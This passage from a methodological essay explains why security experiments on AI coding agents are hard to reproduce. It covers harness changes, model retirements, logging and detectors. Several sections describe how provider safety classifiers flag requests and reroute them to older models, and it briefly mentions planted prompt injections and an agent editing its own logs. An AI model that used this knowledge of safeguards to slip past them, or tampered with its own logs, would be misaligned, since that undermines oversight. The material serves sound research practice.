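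The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on April 16 Anthropic told the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When the company later removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

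The changes overlapped, so a researcher who used Opus 4.6 with default settings throughout the spring would have tested five different configurations:

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning bug | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | high | no | no |
| March 4 to 25 | medium | no | no |
| March 26 to April 6 | medium | yes | no |
| April 7 to 9 | high | yes | no |
| April 10 to 15 | high | no | no |
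| April 16 to 19 | high | no | yes |
| From April 20 | high | no | no |

This table simplifies what happened, since the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and people install updates on different days. The API was unaffected, so a team that sent its tasks directly to Opus 4.6 could have gotten different results from a team using Claude Code, even though both named the model correctly.

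Anthropic itself could not at first reproduce the complaints, either in its staff's everyday use or in its internal evaluations. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and the reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then helped to hide it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Even with access to all the code, the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, so an outside team with 25 runs per task would have had little chance of finding it.

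Nobody has published a measurement of whether these changes made Claude's code less secure. Anthropic described only general quality, and the one figure it gave was the 3% drop in one test. A model that reasons less, or loses its earlier reasoning for writing a check, could plausibly leave more flaws, but researchers whose study spanned these dates could not test this afterwards without knowing the configuration of each run. Long studies are the most likely to span such a change, and one team's tool changed while they were still collecting 400 generated applications.

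Researchers still control the harness better than any other layer. They can keep one installed version for the whole study and set the reasoning effort themselves instead of accepting the default. Two of the three fixes arrived in numbered releases (2.1.101 and 2.1.116), so a later reader could have learned a good deal from the version number. But a team that had frozen Claude Code in early April would have had consistent results from a faulty product that most users had for only two weeks.

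### When the provider withdraws the model

A snapshot stays the same only as long as the provider runs it. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Anthropic now promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, down from at least six months in an earlier version of its *Model Deprecations*. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, whose retirement it announced in 2025, and 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced in 2026.

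The models are available only briefly compared with the time academic publishing takes. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its snapshot date of August 5, 2025. Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. If a team tests a model when it is released, spends some months on the analysis and then waits for peer review, other researchers may have only weeks, or no time at all, to rerun the study after it is published.

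OpenAI's schedule is similar. In a 2026 email to customers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice* on its community forum, the company said it would shut down a set of older models over the following three to six months. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party guide, puts the minimum notice at three months for Codex versions of models and two weeks for previews. The original GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, is due to shut down on December 10, 2026.

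In *Clarification needed*, another forum post, an OpenAI customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated snapshot had gone. If it does, an old script will still run but return results from a different model, whereas if the alias stops working too, the script will fail and the researcher will know that something has changed. Anthropic has said it will retire the undated name for Claude Opus 4.5 together with the dated one.

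Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and OpenAI says it does so to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. Anthropic acknowledges one disadvantage of this, which is that researchers can no longer use the retired models in ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Researchers can also apply for continued access to Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 through its External Researcher Access Program. A team that Anthropic accepts may therefore be able to rerun an experiment on a retired model, but without the original harness and safeguards.

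### Safeguards that change who answers

The most capable models now come with classifiers, separate programs that check each request for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request, the user may get a refusal or an answer from a different model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how this works for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Requests involving offensive techniques, such as building exploits or malware, fall back to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic says that Fable can help with routine security tasks but that users should expect high fallback rates.

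The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something in the project folder can trigger a fallback even when the researcher's request is harmless. Claude Code then stays on the older model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches it back. One suspicious file near the start of a run can therefore mean that Opus 4.8 does most of the work in a study of Fable.

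When a request is flagged, Claude Code automatically switches models by default, while the API returns a refusal unless the researcher has set up a fallback. Two teams could therefore give the same task to the same model and get different results: the team using Claude Code would get code from Opus 4.8, and the team using the API without a fallback would get no code.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier stops Fable in the middle of an answer, a second model can take over if the researcher has set up a fallback. If the researcher is receiving the answer piece by piece, the second model continues from the text Fable has already written, so the answer contains text from both models. If the researcher asked for the whole answer at once, the second model starts again from the beginning.

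After a fallback, the API also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. It identifies the conversation by a hash of its opening content, and the record of the fallback applies across the researcher's whole organisation. A new run that begins with exactly the same text might match that hash. If so, a single flag could send the next hour of supposedly independent runs to the second model.

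Like Fable, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 4.8 for requests such as generating exploits or penetration testing, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users can still scan source code for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar switching early in 2026, when monitors sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

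Some of these systems also treat accounts differently. Anthropic says it is working "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus. OpenAI says its extra checks in the API and Codex can depend on recent activity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. An experiment can therefore affect its own later runs. If a team tests 50 attacks on Monday, the tool may behave differently for them on Tuesday, and differently again for a second team with a new account.

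### Why this hits security experiments hardest

OpenAI expected the rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex to affect only a very small portion of traffic. Most people who study coding tools can probably ignore it, but security researchers can't, because their tasks contain the exploits, attack scripts and planted instructions that the classifiers are built to detect. Legitimate work can also trigger such classifiers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in some new git settings and getting a refusal. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that the company's monitors may affect developers and security professionals while it calibrates the monitors.

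The handling of flagged runs can greatly change a measured rate. Suppose that the project with the missing login page also contains a script that tests the page by attacking it, and that a classifier flags 10 of the 25 runs. Fable completes the other 15 and writes 3 insecure pages. Under Claude Code's default settings, Opus 4.8 takes over the flagged runs and writes 5 more insecure pages, so a team would find 8 of 25 pages insecure (32%) and might report that as Fable's rate. A team using the API without a fallback would find 3 of 15 (20%), or 3 of 25 (12%) if it counted refusals as safe. The 20% may also be wrong, because the excluded runs may be the ones in which the agent opened the attack script and thought harder about security.

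In experiments that attack the tool, a classifier may detect a planted instruction and stop the run. A study of the product should count this as a successful defense, but a study of the model should not, because the run didn't test whether the model would resist the instruction. The researcher has to decide how to count these runs before looking at the results, and needs to know which runs a classifier interrupted.

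Researchers can usually see which model answered. Claude Code shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and the API response includes the model's name. Vaughan describes a similar notice and model field for Codex. Researchers can record the notices and model names, but they cannot see the classifier's version, how close an unflagged request came to being flagged, or how the provider rates their account.

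### Vetted access

Both companies relax their safeguards for security professionals whom they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | organisations |
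| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations |

The program covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable. A university can apply as an organisation, while an independent researcher can get only the lowest tier. One organisation's approval does not carry over to another that the same people run. Approved users may still run into some blocks, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

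OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, formerly known mainly as Trusted Access for Cyber, which has a Blue and a Red tier. OpenAI warns that approval alone does not reduce refusals, because the user must also switch Daybreak on for the request. For GPT-6.2 Astra, switching it on works only with Red approval, and users with Blue approval get the standard safeguards. If a paper states only that its authors "had Daybreak access", readers therefore cannot tell which tier they had or whether they switched it on.

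In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 2026 study from the software company 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Codex and Claude Code to repair six serious vulnerabilities in widely used programs, including Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. They used ChatGPT 5.5 under OpenAI's trusted access and Opus 4.8 under Anthropic's verification program, and few of either model's repairs fully succeeded. Because they disclosed this access, readers can tell that refusals by the standard safeguards are a less likely explanation for the failures.

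It also means that a team without approval may be unable to rerun the study as it was originally run. Even a team approved today might not get the conditions under which Opus 4.8 produced those results, because Anthropic's program had a single level of access when the 1Password researchers began in May 2026, and its current tiers start with Opus 5.5. Researchers with vetted access can record what access they had, but they cannot preserve or share it.

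### What the providers could offer

The companies have good reasons for much of this. Anthropic says that without strong safeguards people could use Fable's abilities for large-scale cyberattacks, and it deliberately made the filters broad. Vetted access is meant to let defenders keep those abilities. The changes to Claude Code were meant to make it faster, cheaper to run or less wordy. A company that froze its product for researchers would also be withholding fixes from its customers.

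But researchers can work with a changing product as long as they know what changed and when, and can request an old version for long enough to repeat a study. This would help the providers too. Anthropic said that users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the problems in Claude Code. Outsiders can produce such examples more easily if they know which version they are using.

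Much of this already exists in some form. Anthropic publishes dated release notes for its API, and its fallback notices show that a company can disclose a model switch without giving up the safeguard. A notice probably gives attackers little help, since a refusal would also tell them that they had hit a filter. Anthropic gives the date of its update to Fable's biology classifier (August 6, 2026) but no date for the cybersecurity classifier. Adding that date would take almost no effort and would let researchers check whether two sets of runs faced the same filter. Keeping snapshots available for longer would take more resources, because each old model takes up servers that a new one could use.

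A changelog also has limits, because a company can list only the changes it knows about. Anthropic could have announced on March 26 that it was clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, but not that a bug would clear it on every turn. It plans to gradually release changes that might reduce the model's abilities, so that it notices problems sooner. This remedy may make things harder for researchers, because two people who use Claude Code on the same day may have different configurations. A changelog would then have to record who received each change as well as when.

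## What has to be logged, and where can it be captured?

Researchers can use a changelog only if they can match its dates to their own runs, so they have to record the details of every run during the experiment. Most of this information passes through their own computers. But Claude Code, Codex and Copilot leave the text of prompts out of their exported logs by default, and some information never leaves the provider's servers.

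### A logging protocol in five levels

The table below groups the fields by how often they change. Study-level fields stay the same for a whole experiment, while a single run can contain hundreds of model calls and tool events, each with its own entry.

| Level | Field | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Protocol version | Rules such as how to count refusals may change during a study |
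| Study | Hash of each task | Confirms that both teams used the same prompt and starting files |
| Study | Detector versions | A new query can change the rate while the code stays the same |
| Run | Tool and harness version | Default settings and the system prompt change between versions |
| Run | Operating system | The agent's commands may work differently on another system |
| Run | Hash of the container (the packaged environment for the run) | Fixes the libraries and programs available to the agent |
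| Run | Permissions and network access | Help determine whether an attempted action succeeds |
| Run | Configuration and memory files | Add text to the prompt that the researcher did not type |
| Run | Start time | Lets readers look up what the provider had changed by then |
| Model call | Model requested and model returned | The two can differ after a fallback or a bug |
| Model call | Settings, including defaults | A default can change without any action by the researcher |
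| Model call | Full request and response | Contain the exact text that the harness sent and received |
| Model call | Request identifier | Links entries about the same call in different logs |
| Model call | Token counts | Can reveal missing context or a change in the amount of reasoning |
| Model call | Stop reason | Distinguishes a finished answer from one that broke off |
| Model call | Errors and retries | A retry may use different parameters from the first attempt |
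| Model call | Refusals and fallback notices | Identify the runs that a classifier interrupted |
| Tool event | Command and arguments | Show what the agent tried to do |
| Tool event | Result | Shows what happened, and becomes part of the next prompt |
| Tool event | Approval, and its source | Distinguishes a harmless agent from one that the harness stopped |
| Output | All files | Allow a re-analysis |
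| Output | Hash of each file | Reveals any later alteration |
| Output | Build result | Determines which programs count in the rate |

A coding tool may run a different model from the one the researcher requested. In its release notes for Claude Code, Anthropic lists a fixed bug that made the program silently ignore the full model names users had chosen for subagents, the helper agents that do part of a main agent's work. A researcher who logged only the configuration would have recorded a model that may never have run.

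Approval logs need more detail than "yes" or "no". Anthropic distinguishes three reasons why Claude Code's automatic mode rejects a command: the classifier blocked it, the check gave no usable verdict, or the classifier was unavailable, for example because of a timeout. If a log contains only the word "rejected", a network fault during an attack looks like a successful defence. Even when the log includes the reason, a check that fails partway can still appear as a block.

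*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested whether coding agents write safer code when given written security requirements for the task. The paper reports the Claude Code version for each experiment (2.1.201 for one set of tasks and 2.1.288 for another) and the model name. The first experiment's audit logs also let Farinha check whether the requirements included ready-made code for the agent to copy. None of the 72 results returned by the requirements server contained source code.

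The same study shows why the detector's version matters. After the agent wrote the code, Farinha fixed a defect in the program that ran the benchmark's tests. The improvement in security appeared with and without the fix, but the result for code that was both secure and working depended on the fix.

### An example record

This record describes one run of the login task. It shows only the first model call and the first tool event, while a real record would have an entry for every call and event.

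```json
{
  "note": "ILLUSTRATIVE: invented tool, model and values",
  "study": {
    "protocol": "login-study 1.2",
    "task": {"id": "login-07", "sha256": "9f2c..."},
    "detectors": {"ExampleScanner": "3.0.1"}
  },
  "run": {
    "id": "login-07-run-113",
    "started": "2026-05-14T09:31:07Z",
    "tool": "ExampleAgent", "harness_version": "4.2.0",
    "os": "Ubuntu 24.04", "container_sha256": "41be...",
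    "permissions": {"mode": "auto", "network": "model API only"},
    "config_sha256": "c03d...", "memory_files": []
  },
  "model_calls": [{
    "gen_ai.request.model": "example-model-2026-02-01",
    "model_returned": "example-model-2026-02-01",
    "settings": {"effort": "medium", "set_by": "default"},
    "request": {"file": "001.request.json", "sha256": "b81f..."},
    "response": {"file": "001.response.json", "sha256": "2a6e..."},
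    "request_id": "req_0017",
    "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens": 18240,
    "gen_ai.usage.output_tokens": 412,
    "gen_ai.response.finish_reasons": ["tool_calls"],
    "errors": [], "retries": 0, "refusal": null, "fallback": null
  }],
  "tool_events": [{
    "command": "write_file",
    "arguments": {"path": "login.py", "content_sha256": "e5d0..."},
    "result": "ok",
    "approval": {"decision": "accept", "source": "classifier"}
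  }],
  "output": {
    "files": {"login.py": "e5d0..."},
    "build": "passed"
  }
}
```

The long texts are in separate files, and the record contains their hashes, shortened here. The hash of login.py is the same in the tool event and in the output, so the file did not change after the agent wrote it. The record includes empty fields such as "refusal": null so that readers can tell whether there was no refusal or nobody logged refusals. Findings and their labels belong in a separate file, since another team may want to replace them.

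The field names that begin with "gen_ai" come from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does while it runs. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains its conventions for generative AI. Tools that follow these conventions use the same field names for model names, token counts and stop reasons.

### Explaining a sudden jump

Suppose that the team behind this record runs the task 100 times in one week and 100 times in the next, and that the share of vulnerable programs rises from 20% to 38%. The task hash, the detector version and the returned model are the same throughout. The team then sorts the runs by harness version:

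| Harness version | Vulnerable, week 1 | Vulnerable, week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| 4.2.0 | no runs | 30 of 60 (50%) |

The tool had updated itself partway through the second week. The old version's rate stayed the same, but the new version's rate was two and a half times as high. A team that had not logged the version would know only that the second week was worse, and might report that the model had deteriorated.

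The table does not prove that the harness caused the jump, because every run with 4.2.0 came after the update, and a change on the provider's servers that day would produce the same pattern. The settings field shows a difference the team can test. Version 4.1.3 used high effort by default, while 4.2.0 uses medium. The team can install both versions and alternate between them, with some of the 4.2.0 runs set to high effort. If high effort brings the new version back to about 20%, the new default is the likely cause. If the old version now also gives 50%, the cause is probably on the servers.

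### What the guidelines require

Researchers need to know the requirements before they start, because they can't later give a journal or conference a version number that nobody recorded. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed guidance for this field. Twenty-two researchers wrote the guidelines, including Angermeir, whose team tried to repeat the 18 studies. The latest revision is from June 2026. The guidelines separate requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should") and ask authors to briefly justify any departure from a recommendation.

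| Topic | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Exact name and version of the model or tool; date of the study; settings that the researchers chose | Default settings; checksums or fingerprints; reasons for choosing the model |
| System design | Architecture; roles of the agents; summary of the tools available to the model; kinds of configuration used, such as instruction files | The configuration files themselves; full list of tools with their definitions |
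| Prompts | All prompts, with examples in the paper; which prompt went to which model version | An account of how the team developed the prompts |
| Logs | Public release of the traces that a paper reports, within the limits of privacy; anonymisation of sensitive parts | Full interaction logs; complete records of tool use, in a format compatible with OpenTelemetry |

If a commercial tool hides some of this, authors must report what they can see and name the rest as a limitation. The rule on logs is stricter for studies of how people use commercial tools, which must publish the full interactions unless these would identify participants or reveal confidential information.

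The requirements are a good minimum, but security experiments need more. "Model or tool" could be read as allowing researchers to report either version, but experiments on a coding agent need both. Reporting default settings is only recommended, although a changed default was one of the causes of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026. In that case, readers could work out the default from the version and date, but only because Anthropic had published an account of the change.

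For benchmark studies with agents, Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing the records of representative runs. These are useful for showing typical behaviour, but they can miss successful attacks, which are often rare. If an agent leaks a private file in 3 of 100 runs and the team publishes 5 transcripts chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains a leak is only 14%. A security team should therefore keep every transcript, even if it publishes only some.

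Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat missing version information as a minor revision in most cases. That is fair when researchers have the information and forgot to include it, but a revision can't supply information they never logged.

### Where researchers can capture the data

Researchers can record a run at five points, each of which misses something.

| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses |
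|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to the provider's API | Requests, responses, returned model, errors | The product's harness, because the researcher's own script replaces it |
| Local recording proxy | Requests that the real harness sends, and the responses | Local events that the harness does not send to the model, such as who approved a command |
| The tool's own session files | Messages, tool calls and results, in order | Possibly the exact request, including text that the harness added |
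| Telemetry, such as OpenTelemetry | Structured entries for calls, tool use and approvals | Prompt text by default, some long content, and any part of the tool that sends no telemetry |
| Screen or editor capture | What the user saw, and when | The full prompt, and usually the exact model |

A recording proxy is a program on the researcher's computer that passes the tool's traffic to the provider and keeps a copy. Using one can slightly change the traffic. For example, Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that Claude Code by default omits a tracing header from requests sent through a custom address. This probably doesn't affect the generated code, but all runs in a study should take the same route.

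**Claude Code** can save much the same data without a proxy. One setting writes every request and response to disk, including the system prompt, conversation and tool definitions that the harness sends. Saving to separate files is the better option, because the alternative cuts each text off at 60 KB by default. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so if every call adds 5 KB, the thirteenth request exceeds that limit.

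Researchers can easily miss some events. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so it does not appear among the errors. Anthropic provides a separate refusal event, which also shows whether the server had already retried the request on another model. The event that stores a tool's output is missing when the call fails. Programs that the agent starts do not inherit the telemetry settings, so researchers need a separate network log to see whether the generated login page sends data anywhere when the agent tests it.

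The project that the agent works on can also affect the log. Its settings cannot turn on Claude Code's telemetry, but they can turn off parts of it unless the researcher has set those options elsewhere. If the project is deliberately hostile, the researcher should set them in the managed settings or in the environment Claude Code is launched from.

The events also change. Claude Code versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could send a "safety event" that included the number of network connections the sandbox had refused. Version 2.1.312 no longer sends it. Even in the earlier versions, most sessions stop sending it when the program next refreshes its feature flags, which let a company change installed software remotely. Two runs of the same version can therefore produce different logs, which is another reason to record the start time.

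**Codex** has a similar export for API requests, prompts, tool approvals and results, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The export is off by default and hides the text of prompts unless the user chooses to include it. The blogger Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), lists the program version, the model and the number of reasoning tokens among the exported data. Vaughan also found that, as of April 2026, Codex sent no telemetry when run as a server for other programs.

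**Copilot** has become much easier to record since Pearce and colleagues tested a preview with no version number. According to OpenTelemetry, Copilot in VS Code now exports data about every agent interaction. With one extra setting, the data include system prompts, tool definitions, arguments and results. OpenTelemetry's description covers agents but not the line-by-line suggestions that the early studies tested.

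Researchers who study such suggestions may still have to record the editor on video. A video shows which suggestion appeared, but not which other files the tool sent as context. Baltes and colleagues recommend saving the exact state of the project under version control at each suggestion, with a list of the files that the tool added automatically.

OpenTelemetry's field names are not final. The monitoring company Dash0 notes that the conventions for generative AI still have the status "Development", so a script that reads today's logs may fail on next year's. Baltes and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which version of the conventions they used. A 2024 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for LLM requests* already required tools that record prompts to offer a way to switch this off, because of personal information and the amount of data. OpenTelemetry's privacy defaults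 suit a company that monitors its staff's tools, but a researcher has to reverse nearly all of them.

### What no capture point can see

Even a complete local log leaves three gaps. One is any instruction that the provider adds on its servers. A log of Claude Code's requests contains the system prompt that the harness sent, but it can't show whether the server added text before the model received it. Baltes and colleagues point out that some companies publish their system prompts and that these prompts change between releases, so the version and date are useful to record even when the prompt is secret.

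Logs can also lack some or all of the model's reasoning. Claude Code removes extended reasoning from the requests and responses it logs, and Codex receives part of the reasoning in encrypted form. Researchers can sometimes record the number of reasoning tokens, which would let them detect a large drop in effort but not explain why the model pasted a visitor's text into an SQL command.

Server-side routing is the hardest to detect. A response can show the right model name even if the request went to a badly configured server, as happened with some requests to Sonnet 4 in August 2025. For some models, OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the model or its server configuration changes. The fingerprint is worth logging because two runs with different fingerprints may not be comparable, although Baltes and colleagues warn that it changes often and that researchers cannot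 go back to an earlier one.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

In April 2026, an audit of session logs became part of the public argument about Claude Code's declining quality. Stella Laurenzo, who runs AI infrastructure at the chip company AMD, published it as issue 42796 in Claude Code's GitHub repository. According to the blog rentierdigital, the audit covered 6,852 sessions from January to early April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The median reasoning length fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March. The number of files Claude read before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

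Session files are good evidence for the drop in reading. They contain the tool calls in order, so anyone with the files can count the reads before each edit. The number of sessions also makes it unlikely that a few odd conversations caused the change. Without saved logs, Laurenzo would only have had an impression that the tool had become careless.

The figures for reasoning are harder to interpret because a session file contains only the reasoning text that the provider returns and the program saves. If the provider switched to shorter summaries or encrypted text, the measured length could fall even though the model reasoned as much as before. An auditor would need to know which kind of text each file contained, and would ideally compare the text's length with the token counts.

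The logs also weren't enough to identify the cause. Anthropic later traced the complaints to three changes in the product. One of them, a lower default effort from March 4, fits a fall in reasoning that month. The third came on April 16, after the audited sessions had ended. But *Issue*, the title under which users of the forum Hacker News discussed the audit, blames updates in February, before any of the three changes. The earlier decline may have had another cause, such as a different kind of work in those weeks, or the date may have been wrong.

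Laurenzo would have needed to give Claude Code the same tasks in January and March, and also send them directly to the API, to separate these explanations. The sessions were ordinary work, not a controlled experiment. All 6,852 came from one source, so they provide a lot of evidence about how the tool behaved there and much less about how it behaved for other users. The reported measures describe how the agent worked, not whether its code became less secure.

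A commenter in the Hacker News discussion quoted a statement in the audit that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it by analysing its own session logs. The counts may still be right, but a model whose quality is in doubt should not be the only check on them. A short script could recount the tool calls. Anthropic's current telemetry includes the effort level of each request, so a similar audit today could sort its sessions by effort and find a changed default within minutes.

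### Protecting the log

An agent that can run commands may edit its own session files, either by accident or because of a planted instruction. The researcher should therefore keep the log under a separate account or on a separate computer, and make it append-only, so that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed.

A chain of hashes makes later changes visible. The researcher calculates the hash of each entry from the entry's text together with the previous hash:

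hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the team should deposit the final hash with an outsider, such as a journal or a public archive, before analysing the results. Farinha registered the study's protocols in dated versions of a code repository, but acknowledges that no third party holds them. Readers therefore have to take Farinha's word that the plan came before the results.

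Software developers can easily keep a transcript with the code it produced. Crosley, a blogger, describes a tool called Memento that retrieves the transcript of a Claude Code or Codex session and attaches it to a Git commit as a "git note". Adding the note does not change the commit's hash, but neither does editing the transcript later, so the transcript needs its own hash.

Researchers use times to match runs to a provider's changes, so the team should synchronise its computers' clocks, record all times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and keep the time in the provider's response where there is one. Claude Code numbers its events, but the numbering starts again when the program restarts, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice. Anthropic advises sorting events by time and using the numbers only to order events with the same time.

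None of this shows that the log was correct when it was written. If the researcher forgot to record the returned model, the hash chain will still pass verification.

### Objections to publishing everything

Full logs can contain passwords and access keys. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry* (2026), warns that Codex exports tool call results even when it hides the user's prompts, and that those results may include the contents of sensitive files. Vaughan recommends a filter that removes text resembling known types of key, but such a filter will miss passwords with no recognisable format. Researchers should not archive the whole Codex settings folder, because it can also contain a file of login credentials, as OpenAI notes.

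A filter that removes secrets can also destroy evidence. If the study measures how often a tool writes passwords directly into programs, removing every password from the published code removes the flaw. The easiest solution is to put only fake credentials in the test environment, so that nothing needs to be removed. If a real one gets in, the researcher can replace it with a fake of the same length and form, mark the change, and check that the detector still gives the same result.

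Personal data need similar treatment. Baltes and colleagues require researchers to anonymise personal identifiers and clearly mark every section they modify. If each person has the same substitute throughout, such as "user 3", readers can still follow who did what. Researchers should check the telemetry as well as the conversations, because Claude Code attaches account identifiers to its usage counts by default.

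Licences or confidentiality may prevent a team from publishing the project the agent worked on. Baltes and colleagues suggest placeholders for proprietary code. If others can obtain the project themselves, the team can publish the project's name, its exact version and the agent's changes, so anyone with legitimate access can rebuild the files. If the project is entirely private, outsiders will have to rely on the team's detector results.

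Transcripts of successful attacks are the hardest logs to publish, because they could help other attackers. A team can immediately publish the success rate, the permissions and a description of the type of attack, and share the full transcripts only with the provider and with researchers who agree to keep them private. It can then publish the transcripts once the provider has fixed the problem. Releasing them in stages slows independent checking but, unlike withholding them permanently, still allows some.

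The team should publish a hash of whatever it withholds, so that a reviewer who later receives the material can confirm it is the same. A plain hash is unsafe for short or predictable text, such as an email address, because someone could hash likely addresses until one matched. The team can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and giving the number only to people who receive the text.

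Storage needs are modest if the team stores each message once and lists the hashes of the messages in each request. A script can then rebuild every request exactly. Storing every request in full takes more space because each one repeats the conversation so far. If each of *n* calls adds *k* kilobytes, and the harness never shortens the conversation, the full requests take up *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes. With 100 calls that each add 5 KB, that is about 25 MB per run, or 63 GB for 2,500 runs. The messages take up only about 0.5 MB per run when each is stored once, or 1.25 GB for the whole study.

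## Who or what decides that the code is insecure?

A complete log shows what a tool wrote, but a detector still has to classify the code as secure or insecure, and detectors can give very different results. In one comparison from 2026, a proof-based detector flagged 162 of 250 programs, while two standard analysers together flagged 19. To interpret a rate of insecure code, readers therefore need to know which detector produced it and which programs the researchers counted.

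### Static analysers

The simplest static analysers search code for suspicious patterns, such as a call to a function known to be dangerous. Others follow data through the program. In the login page's code, such an analyser treats the visitor's text as untrusted and reports a finding if that text can reach a database command without passing through a safe step.

This shows that the code contains a path for untrusted data, but not that an attacker can use it. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) explains that the security company's analyser follows data between functions but does not track the order of statements or distinguish between possible routes through a program. Such an analyser might flag text that the program has already checked and rejected. Veracode limited its tests to four weakness types for which it considers its analyser very accurate.

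Missed flaws are harder to notice than false alarms, because an analyser without a suitable rule returns the same empty result for flawed code as for safe code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) had seven older AI tools write 567 Python programs and searched them for 12 weakness types. CodeQL found no instances of six types. It had no queries for three of them, but had queries for the other three, including SQL injection.

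The team, from Carleton University in Canada, then used the model GPT-4o to look for the six missing types. This produced 436 findings, 51 of them SQL injection. The 436 made up 44% of the study's 995 findings, so CodeQL alone would have produced little more than half the total.

The study does not establish which detector was right about SQL injection. The programs were short and not part of a larger application, so CodeQL may have had no untrusted input to trace. GPT-4o may also have been too strict. In discussing the SQL injection findings, the researchers criticise some code for lacking further input checks even though it used parameterized queries, the usual remedy.

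An analyser's results are easy to repeat if another team has the same version, rules and custom queries. A changed query may explain part of Copilot's apparent improvement between 2021 and 2023. Morkonda and colleagues say they used the "latest versions" of CodeQL and its queries, but a later reader cannot install those versions without the version numbers.

The set of weaknesses the analyser checks for also has to stay the same. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its task targeted, while Morkonda and colleagues checked every program for all 12. For six of the seven tools, Morkonda and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 85% to 90% of the programs. Many of the findings were for debug mode left on in small web applications, a setting that most of the tasks were not designed to test.

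### Executed exploits

A more direct method is to run the program and attack it. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 28 tasks, each of which is to write the server side of a web application. It runs each finished application in a container, tests whether it works, and then tries real exploits against it.

If an exploit succeeds, the program has a vulnerability, at least in that container. The failure of every exploit is much weaker evidence that the program is secure, because BaxBench runs only one to four security tests per task and covers 13 weakness types in total. A program may therefore have a serious flaw that no test attacks. An exploit can also be inconclusive, for example because the application rejects the account the test needs to log in.

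To repeat the verdict, a second team needs the exploit scripts, the container and the test data, including passwords. BaxBench's maintainers have changed the tests for three tasks since version 1.0.0. The container matters because a newer version of a programming language may block an attack that worked on an older one.

### Formal proof and "Broken by Default"

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a detector called COBALT, which finds suspicious lines by pattern and passes some of them to Z3, a proof tool. A proof tool turns a question about code into a formula and searches for values that make the formula true. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the detector.

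Their main example is a line of C that reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of 4 bytes each. If the computer calculates the size in 32 bits, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³². For *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, the calculation is:

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which leaves a remainder of 4

The program then reserves 4 bytes for more than a billion numbers and may write far beyond the reserved memory. COBALT uses Z3 to check whether any 32-bit value of *n* makes the calculated size smaller than *n*. Z3 finds a value like this one, which the paper calls a witness.

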